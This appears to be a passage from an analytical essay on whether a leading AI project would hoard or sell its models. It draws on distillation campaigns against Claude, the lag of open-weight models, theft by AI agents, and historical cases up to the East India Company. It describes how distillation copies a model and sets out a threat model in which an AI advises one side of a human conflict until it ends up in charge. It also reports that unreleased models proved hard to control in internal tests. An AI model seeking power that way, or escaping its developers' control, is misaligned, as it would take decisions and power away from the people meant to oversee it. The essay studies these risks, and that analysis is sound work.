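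A project can stop publishing its research without giving up customers, so leaks through publication aren't a reason to hoard. Leaks through staff are harder to prevent. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed, and that can save a rival months. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about what models can do. Rivals who hear of a milestone learn that there is a method worth looking for, even if they don't learn what it is.

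Rivals can also catch up without any leak, by making the same discovery themselves. Hoarding does nothing to prevent that.

### Selling a service without its secrets

When Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project would keep its innovations to itself, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that it could sell access to them without revealing how they worked. Google has done this with its search algorithms for decades. Users see the results, while the program that ranks them stays on Google's computers. An AI company could likewise sell answers and keep its weights and methods secret, and Wei Dai suggested adding controls to stop customers from using the service for AI research. Kokotajlo liked the point, and later wrote that any company able to charge for a technology without revealing how to build it would obviously do so.

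If this works, a seller can earn revenue and keep its lead, so it has much less reason to hoard. But this is harder with AI than with search. A request to speed up a program that trains a neural network looks much like any other programming request, and a rival can split a project into pieces that each look harmless. Rivals can also learn more from a model's answers than from a page of search results, which shows only which sites came first for one query. A worked solution to a programming problem is an example that another model can learn from.

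### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation uses such examples. The copier writes many questions about the skill it wants, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's parameters to make that model more likely to give the saved answer to each question. If the questions are varied enough, the model also gets better at similar ones it hasn't seen. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

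In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. They made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. The developers mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

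Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through account data, in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

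The copying was probably cheap. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would total about 33 billion tokens. Even at the $50 per million that Anthropic now charges for Fable 5.1's output, those tokens would cost about $1.7 million. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the copied answers could only have supplemented the developers' own training.

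Distillation transfers the skills the copier asks about. The copier doesn't get the weights or the methods behind them, and it still needs chips and a capable model of its own. It also has to wait until the stronger model is available, which makes distillation better for catching up than for overtaking. A copier may get further if it uses the stronger model to create tasks for reinforcement learning, because its own model can keep improving by training on them.

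Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic says their progress depends on it "in significant part". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded much the same in November, and added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Just Security reports that OpenAI has also complained about DeepSeek to another congressional committee. But Anthropic didn't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers, and 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and normal industry practice begins.

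Stratechery considers it a real problem that developers train models on a stronger model's answers, but points out that both sides have an interest in how serious the problem looks. Leading developers want to protect their prices, and they would find chips easier to get if open-weight models were less useful. Almost everyone else benefits from cheap copies and has a reason to play the problem down. A developer could measure how much the answers help by training two copies of the same model, one with them and one without.

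Stratechery also saw a commercial advantage in Anthropic's decision in April to offer Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 companies, since this protected the model against distillation. But Fortune (2026) wrote that month that an unauthorised group had reportedly been using the model since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

### How far behind the followers are

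Test scores give a rough measure of how fast rivals catch up, whether through leaks or their own discoveries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had beaten it by 3 December, so its lag had grown by the 29 days in between, to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

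Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's index puts open-weight models an average of four months behind since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

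It is doubtful that the gap is closing. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, found that it had been shrinking on one popular index since 2024, and that a straight line through the data would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't trust the line, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. He was right, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though on a different index. Raschka's figures for the lag at release don't show a clear trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

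Open-weight models may also look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

The lag also varies by skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of hacking ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated computer networks. It matched Anthropic's June model on three of them, about five months after that model came out, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs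 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In July, AISI had estimated that the lag in hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, but followers did not take unusually long to catch up. This is a weak test of hoarding, because the company was also selling the closely related Fable 5 to the public.

Companies that keep their weights private are often closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached by early February. Later that month, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, but these scores are too uncertain to rank the three. The companies could have learned from one another's models, but they also hire from the same pool of researchers and work on the same problems. If hiring the same people and working on the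 same problems keeps them level, a company would gain little time by refusing to sell.

All these comparisons are between models that companies have released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a rival that releases an equal model four months later is ten months behind the date the company's staff first had theirs. But the rival may also have a better model that it hasn't released, so nobody outside these companies knows how far apart their best models are.

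### Leaks when research speeds up

In his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. Suppose a project makes ten discoveries a month and each stays secret for six months. At any time, it has 60 secrets. If it starts making 100 discoveries a month and each still stays secret for six months, it has 600. The number would stay at 60 only if each discovery stayed secret for about 18 days.

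His reason was that people, companies and the internet would be much the same as before. Human spies, for example, would still have to work their way up to trusted positions. He wasn't very confident, and allowed that AI might make spying either easier or harder. He also thought a single company could keep secrets more easily than a large coalition, because somebody among the coalition's many people and firms would leak or sell them. One reader added that a rival who stole the leader's code might need more than a few months to learn to use it well. Another reader expected this learning to speed up along with everything else.

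Distillation doesn't fit Kokotajlo's assumption very well. MiniMax needed only a day to start copying a new model, and AI can automate much of the work. But a project that sells nothing largely avoids distillation, so his argument is more plausible for a hoarder than for a seller.

A hoarder's AI can still be stolen, and AI is also making theft faster. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that they went in through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the intrusion exposed meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said the agents hadn't reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations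 with Claude. It also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had shut off the access the same day.

A company with no customers would still need systems for hiring, paying and messaging its staff, and meeting notes can reveal what its researchers are working on. The intrusion is not evidence that anyone could steal the weights that quickly. If thieves got them, they would have the whole model at once, including skills that nobody had thought to copy. They would still need chips to run it, and the weights alone wouldn't show them how to build the next model.

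### How long a hoarder could stay ahead

A leading company that sells access can currently expect to stay up to about two months ahead of its closest rivals and three to six months ahead of the best open-weight models. A hoarder would probably keep its lead for longer, but nobody has measured how much longer. Because the leading companies are so close, a lead of less than a year seems more likely than one of several years.

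If better algorithms triple chips' productivity each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a four-month lead makes each chip about 1.4 times as productive, and a ten-month lead 2.5 times. The earlier example of a thirty-year lead had the same 2.5 ratio, but here it applies only to how efficiently a project uses its chips, so a rival could make up for it with 2.5 times as many chips.

If progress became ten times faster and rivals were still four months behind, the leader's chips would be almost 40 times as productive as theirs. A hoarder would no longer have customers who could copy its model, so whether its rivals stayed four months behind would depend mostly on how much faster theft and independent discovery became.

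## What earlier inventors, companies and states did

No one has yet seen an AI project hoard a strong lead for years, but owners of other valuable technologies have faced much the same choice between selling and hoarding. We can compare their cases by asking whether the owner could have chosen differently, what decided the choice, how long the secret or lead lasted, and whether the owner went on to gain power.

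### The cotton gin

In 1794 Eli Whitney patented a cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. He and his partner, Phineas Miller, decided not to sell it. They planned to install gins across the American South and clean planters' cotton for a charge of two-fifths, paid in cotton, according to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*. In modern terms, they were selling access to the machine.

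The plan failed because the machine was easy to copy. Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Made Cotton King* notes that anyone with a few tools and basic carpentry skills could build a crude version. A planter who did so avoided the partners' two-fifths charge. Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq* prints a letter of April 1799 in which Miller complained that there were illicit gins in every part of Georgia. He wrote that jurors in Augusta had agreed among themselves never to find for the partners, whatever the merits. The patent law was also badly worded, and Congress didn't correct it until 1800.

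By then the partners wanted to sell licences, but few planters would pay for something they could already use for free. State governments were better customers. Whitney and Miller asked South Carolina for $100,000 and settled for $50,000. The National Archives dates this to 1802, but Whitney described the vote in a letter of 20 December 1801. The state paid $20,000, then annulled the contract and sued for its money back, though it relented in 1804. In Georgia the partners brought more than sixty suits before a court ruled on the merits of their claim, by which time thirteen of the patent's fourteen years had passed.

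The partners could have offered cheap licences from the start, before planters had learned to build their own gins, but with juries like Augusta's, even that might not have worked. Olmsted makes the partners' lead look bigger than it was. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* calls Olmsted's book a hagiography and points out that older gins, which squeezed the cotton between rollers, stayed in wide use into the 1820s because Whitney's machine tore the fibres. Other makers soon improved Whitney's design by replacing its wire teeth with circular saws.

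Whitney eventually got rich by making muskets for the government. The gin brought him no power, but cotton made the planters richer, and they used their wealth to buy more land and enslave more people.

### A share of the coal saved

James Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, had a machine that was harder to copy and a patent that held up better. Watt's steam engine burned far less coal than the older Newcomen engine. He patented it in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800. The partners mostly left others to build the engines and charged customers a yearly fee equal to a third of their savings on coal (O'Sullivan 2021, *Power & Profit*, drawing on the firm's archive).

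Boulton and Watt's best customers were the copper mines of Cornwall, which needed engines to pump out water and had to bring in their coal by sea. Boulton told Watt in 1777 to "remember there is but one County of Cornwall". To hoard the engine, they would have had to buy mines, and both were short of money.

Their calculation for the Chasewater mine shows how the fee worked. The new engine would burn 2.5 weys of coal a day (a wey was a local measure), and two old engines doing the same work would burn 6.5. At £2.575 a wey, the mine would save £10.30 a day, or £3,090 over 300 working days. The fee would be a third of that, or £1,030 a year. Coal for the new engine would cost about £1,930 a year, so the fee would add more than half to that cost.

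The mine owners objected to these sums almost from the beginning, and O'Sullivan thinks they had a point. At the Poldice mine, the old engines in the comparison would have burned so much coal that the mine would have shut down. Poldice therefore owed a fee on a saving that was partly imaginary, and by the partners' tables that fee came to between 80 and 100% of what the mine actually spent on coal for the new engine. The partners had to offer discounts. Boulton had hoped for £12,000 a year from Cornwall, but the fees peaked at £9,241 in 1786 and then declined.

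Boulton did seek a kind of power when he and some associates set up the Cornish Metal Company in 1785 to control the price of British copper. But rival mines in Anglesey, where the ore lay near the surface and could be reached without steam engines, were producing about 60% as much copper as all of Cornwall. The cartel failed, and the Cornish mines cut their output. In October 1787, 400 miners who were angry that the engines had stopped marched on the house of one of Boulton's associates, and Boulton left his own lodgings by the back way.

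According to World History Encyclopedia's *Watt Steam Engine*, the partners' patent protection lasted 31 years, during which they sold almost 500 engines. Engines improved quickly after it ended. From 1811, Cornish engineers published monthly figures on how much work each engine did per unit of coal, and by the 1840s the average had more than tripled. Much of the gain came from high-pressure steam, which Watt had thought too dangerous. Even so, the episode supports Hanson's view that an owner who shuts out other users loses their improvements.

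### Bessemer's two inventions

Henry Bessemer, an English engineer, hoarded one invention and tried to sell another. In the 1840s he worked out how to use machines to make bronze powder, which gave wallpaper and ornaments a gold finish. His first customer paid 80 shillings a pound, while a contract with his backer fixed the whole cost of production at five and a half shillings.

Bessemer thought a patent would be useless, because nobody could tell from the bronze powder which machine had made it. Secrecy was practical because the product was small and valuable, so it needed only a small factory, and he had made the machines almost fully automatic. Apart from an engine driver, he needed only his wife's three brothers to run them. When a visitor from Bavaria tried to buy the secret, Bessemer described a made-up process that could not work. The family kept the real process secret for about 35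 years. Bostrom expects an AI project to leak less as machines replace its staff, and the bronze factory is a small example of this.

Secrecy kept the price of the powder high. Once the method was public, it sold for less than three shillings a pound. Bessemer himself regretted that no outsider had improved the machines while they were secret.

His other invention turned molten pig iron into steel by blowing air through it. He couldn't have hidden a steelworks, and he needed the iron industry's furnaces and customers, so he patented the process and announced it in August 1856. Five firms applied for licences immediately, according to Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history. Within a month Bessemer had sold £27,000 worth of licences. One ironworks paid £10,000, plus a farthing a ton, for the right to make 20,000 tons a year.

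Then the licensees tried the process and got worthless metal. Bessemer had happened to experiment with iron that contained little phosphorus, and theirs contained a lot. He hadn't known that this mattered. He bought the licences back for £32,500, more than he had sold them for, and spent two years finding out what had gone wrong.

By the time Bessemer could make good steel, nobody believed him. He offered licences at £2 a ton, but every large steelmaker in Sheffield insisted on exclusive rights, and he refused. So in 1858 he and his partners opened their own steelworks in the city, mainly to persuade others to buy licences. By his account they undercut the other makers by £10 to £15 a ton; WEHD's *Sir Henry Bessemer* gives the figure as £20. They also let prospective licensees inspect the works. In fourteen years the five partners made 81 times the money they had put in, and Bessemer earned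 more than a million pounds from royalties.

### A secret that was hard to sell

For about a century, only the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons and physicians, had the obstetric forceps, whose two curved blades grip a baby's head during a difficult birth. Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, was probably the first to use them, according to the Science Museum Group. The family carried the forceps to births in an ornate box and kept them out of sight, according to Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of invention.

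The Chamberlens kept their method secret, but they tried several times to sell it. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to offer it to the French government. François Mauriceau, a leading obstetrician, asked him to deliver a woman with a severely deformed pelvis. He failed, and both she and the baby died (Hektoen International, 2025). In the 1680s the family tried to get a patent and to sell the secret to English practitioners, but failed at both. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition, hidden with the family's instruments, in which one of the Chamberlens hinted that he would reveal the method if the House of Commons paid him.

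This is an extreme case of Arrow's paradox, since anyone who saw the forceps could have had a copy made. The family also had good reason to keep the secret if they couldn't sell it. According to Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh built up a large practice in London and made a fortune. Phillips adds that nobody will forgive the family for withholding something that suffering women needed so badly.

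Hugh finally found buyers for the forceps in the Netherlands. The Science Museum Group dates the sale to 1692, while the historian Adrian Wilson puts it around 1694. Hektoen International says Hugh sold only one of the two blades. The Dutch surgeons then sold the secret among themselves until about 1750. Wilson finds no sign that anyone outside the family had the forceps before the 1690s, but by the early 1730s practitioners in three countries were using versions of them.

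The forceps brought the Chamberlens money and posts at court but no power over their profession. In 1634 another Peter Chamberlen proposed to make London's midwives a corporation with himself as governor. The physicians opposed him and the plan failed. History Today's *Doctor Chamberlen's Forceps* quotes the College of Physicians' record of the dispute. In 1649, after further arguments over the midwives, he lost his fellowship of the college.

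### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, is a more recent example of an owner that keeps its best product for itself. The mathematician Jim Simons founded the firm, which started its Medallion fund in 1988. The fund uses computer models to find small, short-lived patterns in prices. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had bought out the remaining ones by 2005. In a history of the firm, the journalist Gregory Zuckerman calculated that Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018.

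Renaissance keeps its Medallion fund at roughly $10 billion and pays out the profits, because the fund's trades move prices against it and it earns less on each dollar as it grows. Investors would have put in more money if the firm had let them. Instead, it sells outsiders other funds, which can absorb more money but have done much worse. This is close to an AI company selling a weaker model and keeping its best one for itself.

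Medallion has kept its lead for more than thirty years, long enough to make several of its staff billionaires, but the lead applies to a limited supply of profitable trades. That supply was too small for $10 billion to grow at 66% a year, which would have turned it into about $1.6 trillion in a decade. This limit is the most useful part of the example when judging hoarders.

Money bought some political influence, but on opposite sides. Simons was among the largest donors to the Democrats, and Robert Mercer, who ran the firm with a colleague after him, was among the largest donors to the Republicans. The fund's success did not put it beyond the government's reach either. In 2021 its current and former executives agreed to a tax settlement that may have cost them as much as $7 billion.

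### Britain's ban on exporting machines

States have more ways than companies to keep a technology at home. In 1719 Britain banned recruiting certain skilled workers to go abroad, and over the following decades it extended the ban to the textile trades. Parliament also banned the export of tools for making cotton cloth in 1774, and added machines, models and plans in 1781.

Samuel Slater got around the law by carrying no plans. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, who had patented a water-powered spinning machine in 1769. In 1789 Slater sailed for New York, reportedly passing as a farm worker. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had copies of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory and experience, and they were spinning cotton by water power in December 1790. Arkwright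 had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Britain's lead over America had lasted 19 years. By the end of 1809 the United States had 62 cotton mills, according to a report by Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin.

Britain restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Many British engineers wanted to sell their machines abroad, but cotton manufacturers didn't want foreign competitors to have them. Smuggling made the restrictions look increasingly pointless, and Parliament lifted those on workers in 1824 and the last ones on machinery in 1843.

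Britain did become the world's leading industrial and naval power in these years. The export ban can't explain much of that, because machines got out despite it, and Britain kept its lead in cotton for decades after Americans and other Europeans had them. Britain's cheap coal, skilled workers and access to overseas markets were much harder for other countries to acquire.

### Four years with the only bomb

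The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

The United States shared fewer nuclear secrets with Britain after the war than during it. Britain had started its own project first, and in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work. British scientists helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. But in August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred officials from giving nuclear secrets to any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement. The law delayed Britain's bomb but did not prevent it. The British government decided in January 1947 to build one alone and tested it in October 1952. After Britain had also developed a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the law in 1958 so that the two countries could work together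 again.

The law could not protect secrets that had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, though it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. The most important fact, that such a bomb would work, became public at Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, a month after the Central Intelligence Agency had judged that the most likely date for one was the middle of 1953.

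The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 needed about two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. This supports the reader of Grace's post who thought that losing a few cities would only have prompted Stalin to occupy the rest of Europe.

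Threats didn't work very well either. The Soviet Union began blockading West Berlin in June 1948, even though only the Americans had the bomb. By then the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and few voters wanted another war. Truman also thought of the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and was reluctant to use it again.

Anyone inside the government who wanted to use the nuclear monopoly to seize power would have faced other obstacles. The McMahon Act gave a civilian commission custody of the bombs, so the generals who commanded the bombers did not control the weapons. The stockpile was growing fast when the monopoly ended in the summer of 1949, and the monopoly might have become decisive if it had lasted until 1953.

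### How the East India Company came to rule

The English East India Company is the best example of a business that took over a state. Elizabeth I gave its merchants a monopoly of English trade with Asia on 31 December 1600. Local rulers let them set up trading posts on the Indian coast, where they bought cotton cloth, silk and spices. The company had no important technology to hoard, and for 150 years it had little power on land.

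In 1661 Charles II gave the East India Company the unusual right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and it fortified its main settlements at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire, a strong state that then governed most of India, to get better terms of trade. Despite its wealth and legal rights, the company lost badly. The emperor Aurangzeb made it apologise and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before he let it trade again.

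The Mughal empire weakened after Aurangzeb died in 1707. Provincial governors became independent in practice and fought over the succession. In the 1740s, while Britain and France were at war, their trading companies in southern India began to train Indian soldiers in European methods. In 1746 a few hundred men under French command drove off a much larger army of the local ruler, the nawab of the Carnatic. Both companies had raised their troops to protect their trade, but they began hiring them out when they saw that rival princes would pay well, in cash or in the right to collect taxes from a district.

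Bengal, the richest province, came next. In 1756 its nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta after the company strengthened its defences without his permission. Robert Clive retook the town and then joined a plot by the nawab's bankers and generals to overthrow him. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Much of the nawab's army stood aside because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, was in the plot. The company made Mir Jafar nawab, and he gave it money in return. A House of Commons committee later found that Bengal's rulers had given the company's officials more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765.

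A commenter under Grace's post cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as cases where a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and might advise one side in a human war until it ended up in charge. The East India Company's victory at Plassey fits his description well. The company had better infantry, but it won mainly because powerful people in Bengal thought they could use it against their own ruler.

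They couldn't get rid of the company afterwards. Its employees traded on their own account and claimed the company's exemption from customs duties, which ruined local merchants. Mir Qasim, whom the company had put in Mir Jafar's place, responded in 1763 by abolishing the duties for everyone. This put all traders on equal terms, which ended the Englishmen's advantage and led to war. In October 1764, at Buxar, the company defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor.

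In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbouring provinces. Clive told the directors in London to expect 25 million rupees a year. He set aside 6 million for the army and administration, 4.2 million for the nawab and 2.6 million for the emperor. That left 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million. The company had always had to ship silver to India to pay for its purchases, but it could now use the tax revenue to buy Bengal's cloth.

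This step made the takeover hard to reverse. Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought in more taxes. Indian bankers would also lend to the company in wartime because its income was dependable. The rulers of Mysore and the Maratha states soon adopted its military methods, hiring European officers and making good cannon, and in 1780 Mysore destroyed a company force at Pollilur. But the company could survive defeats, and by the first years of the nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers and had beaten its main rivals.

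The directors hadn't planned this. They usually preferred trade to conquest because wars were expensive, and they told their officials so. But a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, and officials there could make a fortune from a war before anyone in London objected, so for long periods the owners did not control their own company.

Kokotajlo expected others to tax, nationalise or copy a company that tried to take over by selling, and all three happened to the East India Company. In 1767 the British government made it pay £400,000 a year. Its profits were smaller than Clive had promised, partly because the army cost so much and partly because a severe famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The company went on collecting taxes during the famine, but by 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and had to ask for help. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating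 Act, which set up a governor-general and a supreme court.

From then on, the state took control in stages. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and all its commercial business in 1833. For its last 25 years in power, the company was a private corporation that governed India but no longer traded. The Crown took over the government of India after the rebellion of 1857.

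Parliament first passed an act to regulate the East India Company 16 years after Plassey, and the company's rule ended 101 years after the battle. Parliament could overrule the company at any time because it controlled the company's charter, and this check eventually worked for Britain. The rulers of Bengal had no such power, and they didn't get their country back when Britain nationalised the company.

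### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could the owner have done otherwise? | What settled the matter | How long the secret or lead lasted | Did power follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton gin | Yes, by selling cheap licences early | Easy copying and hostile juries | About five years in practice | No |
| Watt's engine | Hardly, without mines of their own | Debt, and a patent they could enforce | 31 years, by law | No; a copper cartel failed |
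| Bronze powder | Yes | A patent would not have protected it | About 35 years | No |
| Bessemer steel | Yes, by selling one maker exclusive rights | Buyers' disbelief | The life of the patents | No |
| Forceps | They tried to sell | They couldn't prove its value safely | About a century | No, apart from posts at court |
| Medallion | Yes | More money would have lowered returns | More than 30 years so far | Some political influence |
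| Textile machines | Yes, by allowing exports | Manufacturers' fear of competition | 19 years, over America | Britain led, mostly for other reasons |
| Atomic bomb | Yes, by sharing it with Britain | Fear of spreading the weapon | Four years | Influence, but not domination |
| East India Company | Yes, by keeping to trade | Weak local rulers and officials' greed | It had little lead in technology | Yes, over most of India |

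Eight of the nine owners had a technology worth guarding, and none of those eight used it to take over a state. The ninth did take over a state, but it had very little to guard. Eight cases are too few to show that hoarding is safe. Even if they were a random sample, a course that leads to a takeover 31% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none in eight cases.

These cases aren't a random sample either. They are famous partly because the secret came out, and no table would include an owner whose secret never did. We know how Bessemer made bronze powder because he chose to tell the story. Better evidence that the Chamberlens had the forceps emerged only in 1813, when someone found their instruments hidden in a house in Essex.

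The cases also can't test Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a hoarder to win, because none of these technologies could improve itself. Medallion couldn't reinvest its profits once the fund reached a certain size. The closest thing to a runaway process was the company's cycle of taxes and conquest, which took about half a century and didn't depend on a secret.

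## What AI companies have done, and who decides

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. The full model could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

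OpenAI could have published the full model immediately, as AI researchers usually did at the time, and many criticised the company for holding it back. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI published the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had waited because it feared misuse, but with another version already public, waiting longer would have given very little protection.

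Nobody was paying for GPT-2, but its successor, GPT-3, was good enough to sell. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to it through an API while keeping the weights to itself. The company explained that sales would fund research, that few customers could run a model that large themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it. By then it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI had both financial and safety reasons to sell access, so GPT-3 is a much better example than GPT-2 of Grace's claim that circumstances determine the choice.

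### Mythos for some, Fable for everyone

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $125 per million output tokens.

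*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Mythos was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card, a technical account of a model and its risks, without also selling the model. Anthropic's own staff were already using Mythos widely, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity. Anthropic therefore had good reason to hoard the model. But it also gave Mythos to its competitors Google and Microsoft, which is hard to explain if the aim was to get ahead of rivals.

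According to Stratechery, the limited release also had commercial reasons. Besides saving scarce chips and making the model harder to copy, it let Anthropic focus on customers who could pay a high price, and it would help keep prices up later.

In April, safety and commerce both gave Anthropic reasons for a limited release, so that decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. The company's next release is better evidence. Anthropic had said it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5 to the public while reserving the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users. A shortage of chips can't explain why only some customers can use Mythos, because both models need about the same computing power to answer the same question. Fear of copying explains little, since a rival can copy most of the model's skills through Fable. Fable's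 limits on hacking and biology therefore look like a real safety measure. Chips may still have affected the timing, as Anthropic arranged to use SpaceX's data centre only shortly before it released Fable.

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. When the safeguards flag a Fable user's question, an older and weaker model usually answers it. On other questions, Fable appears to be nearly as capable as Mythos. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Anthropic had planned to charge for Mythos Preview seven months earlier.

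Soon after Anthropic's April decision, OpenAI planned to give its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first to selected "cyber defenders", Hart reported for The Verge. Two fierce competitors in the same position did much the same thing, as Grace would expect, though neither was legally required to. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks. Unlike the other two companies, Moonshot was trying to catch up and had less to lose by giving its model away. But its decision shows that a developer with such a model can release it.

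### The models nobody can buy

Mills reports that Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with a model that outsiders can't use, and that OpenAI used another unreleased model to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Both companies shared the results but kept the models. Publishing a proof is excellent advertising, and although rivals get the mathematics, they learn little about how to build the AI that found it.

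The companies could, in principle, have sold these models. Mills's sources said the companies were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The proposal to keep future models for internal use fell between those positions. In one version, outsiders would still benefit because companies would build products for business, science and mathematics on a model that customers never used directly. Big Technology had proposed something similar in July for commercial reasons, so a company could adopt this policy out of fear or for profit.

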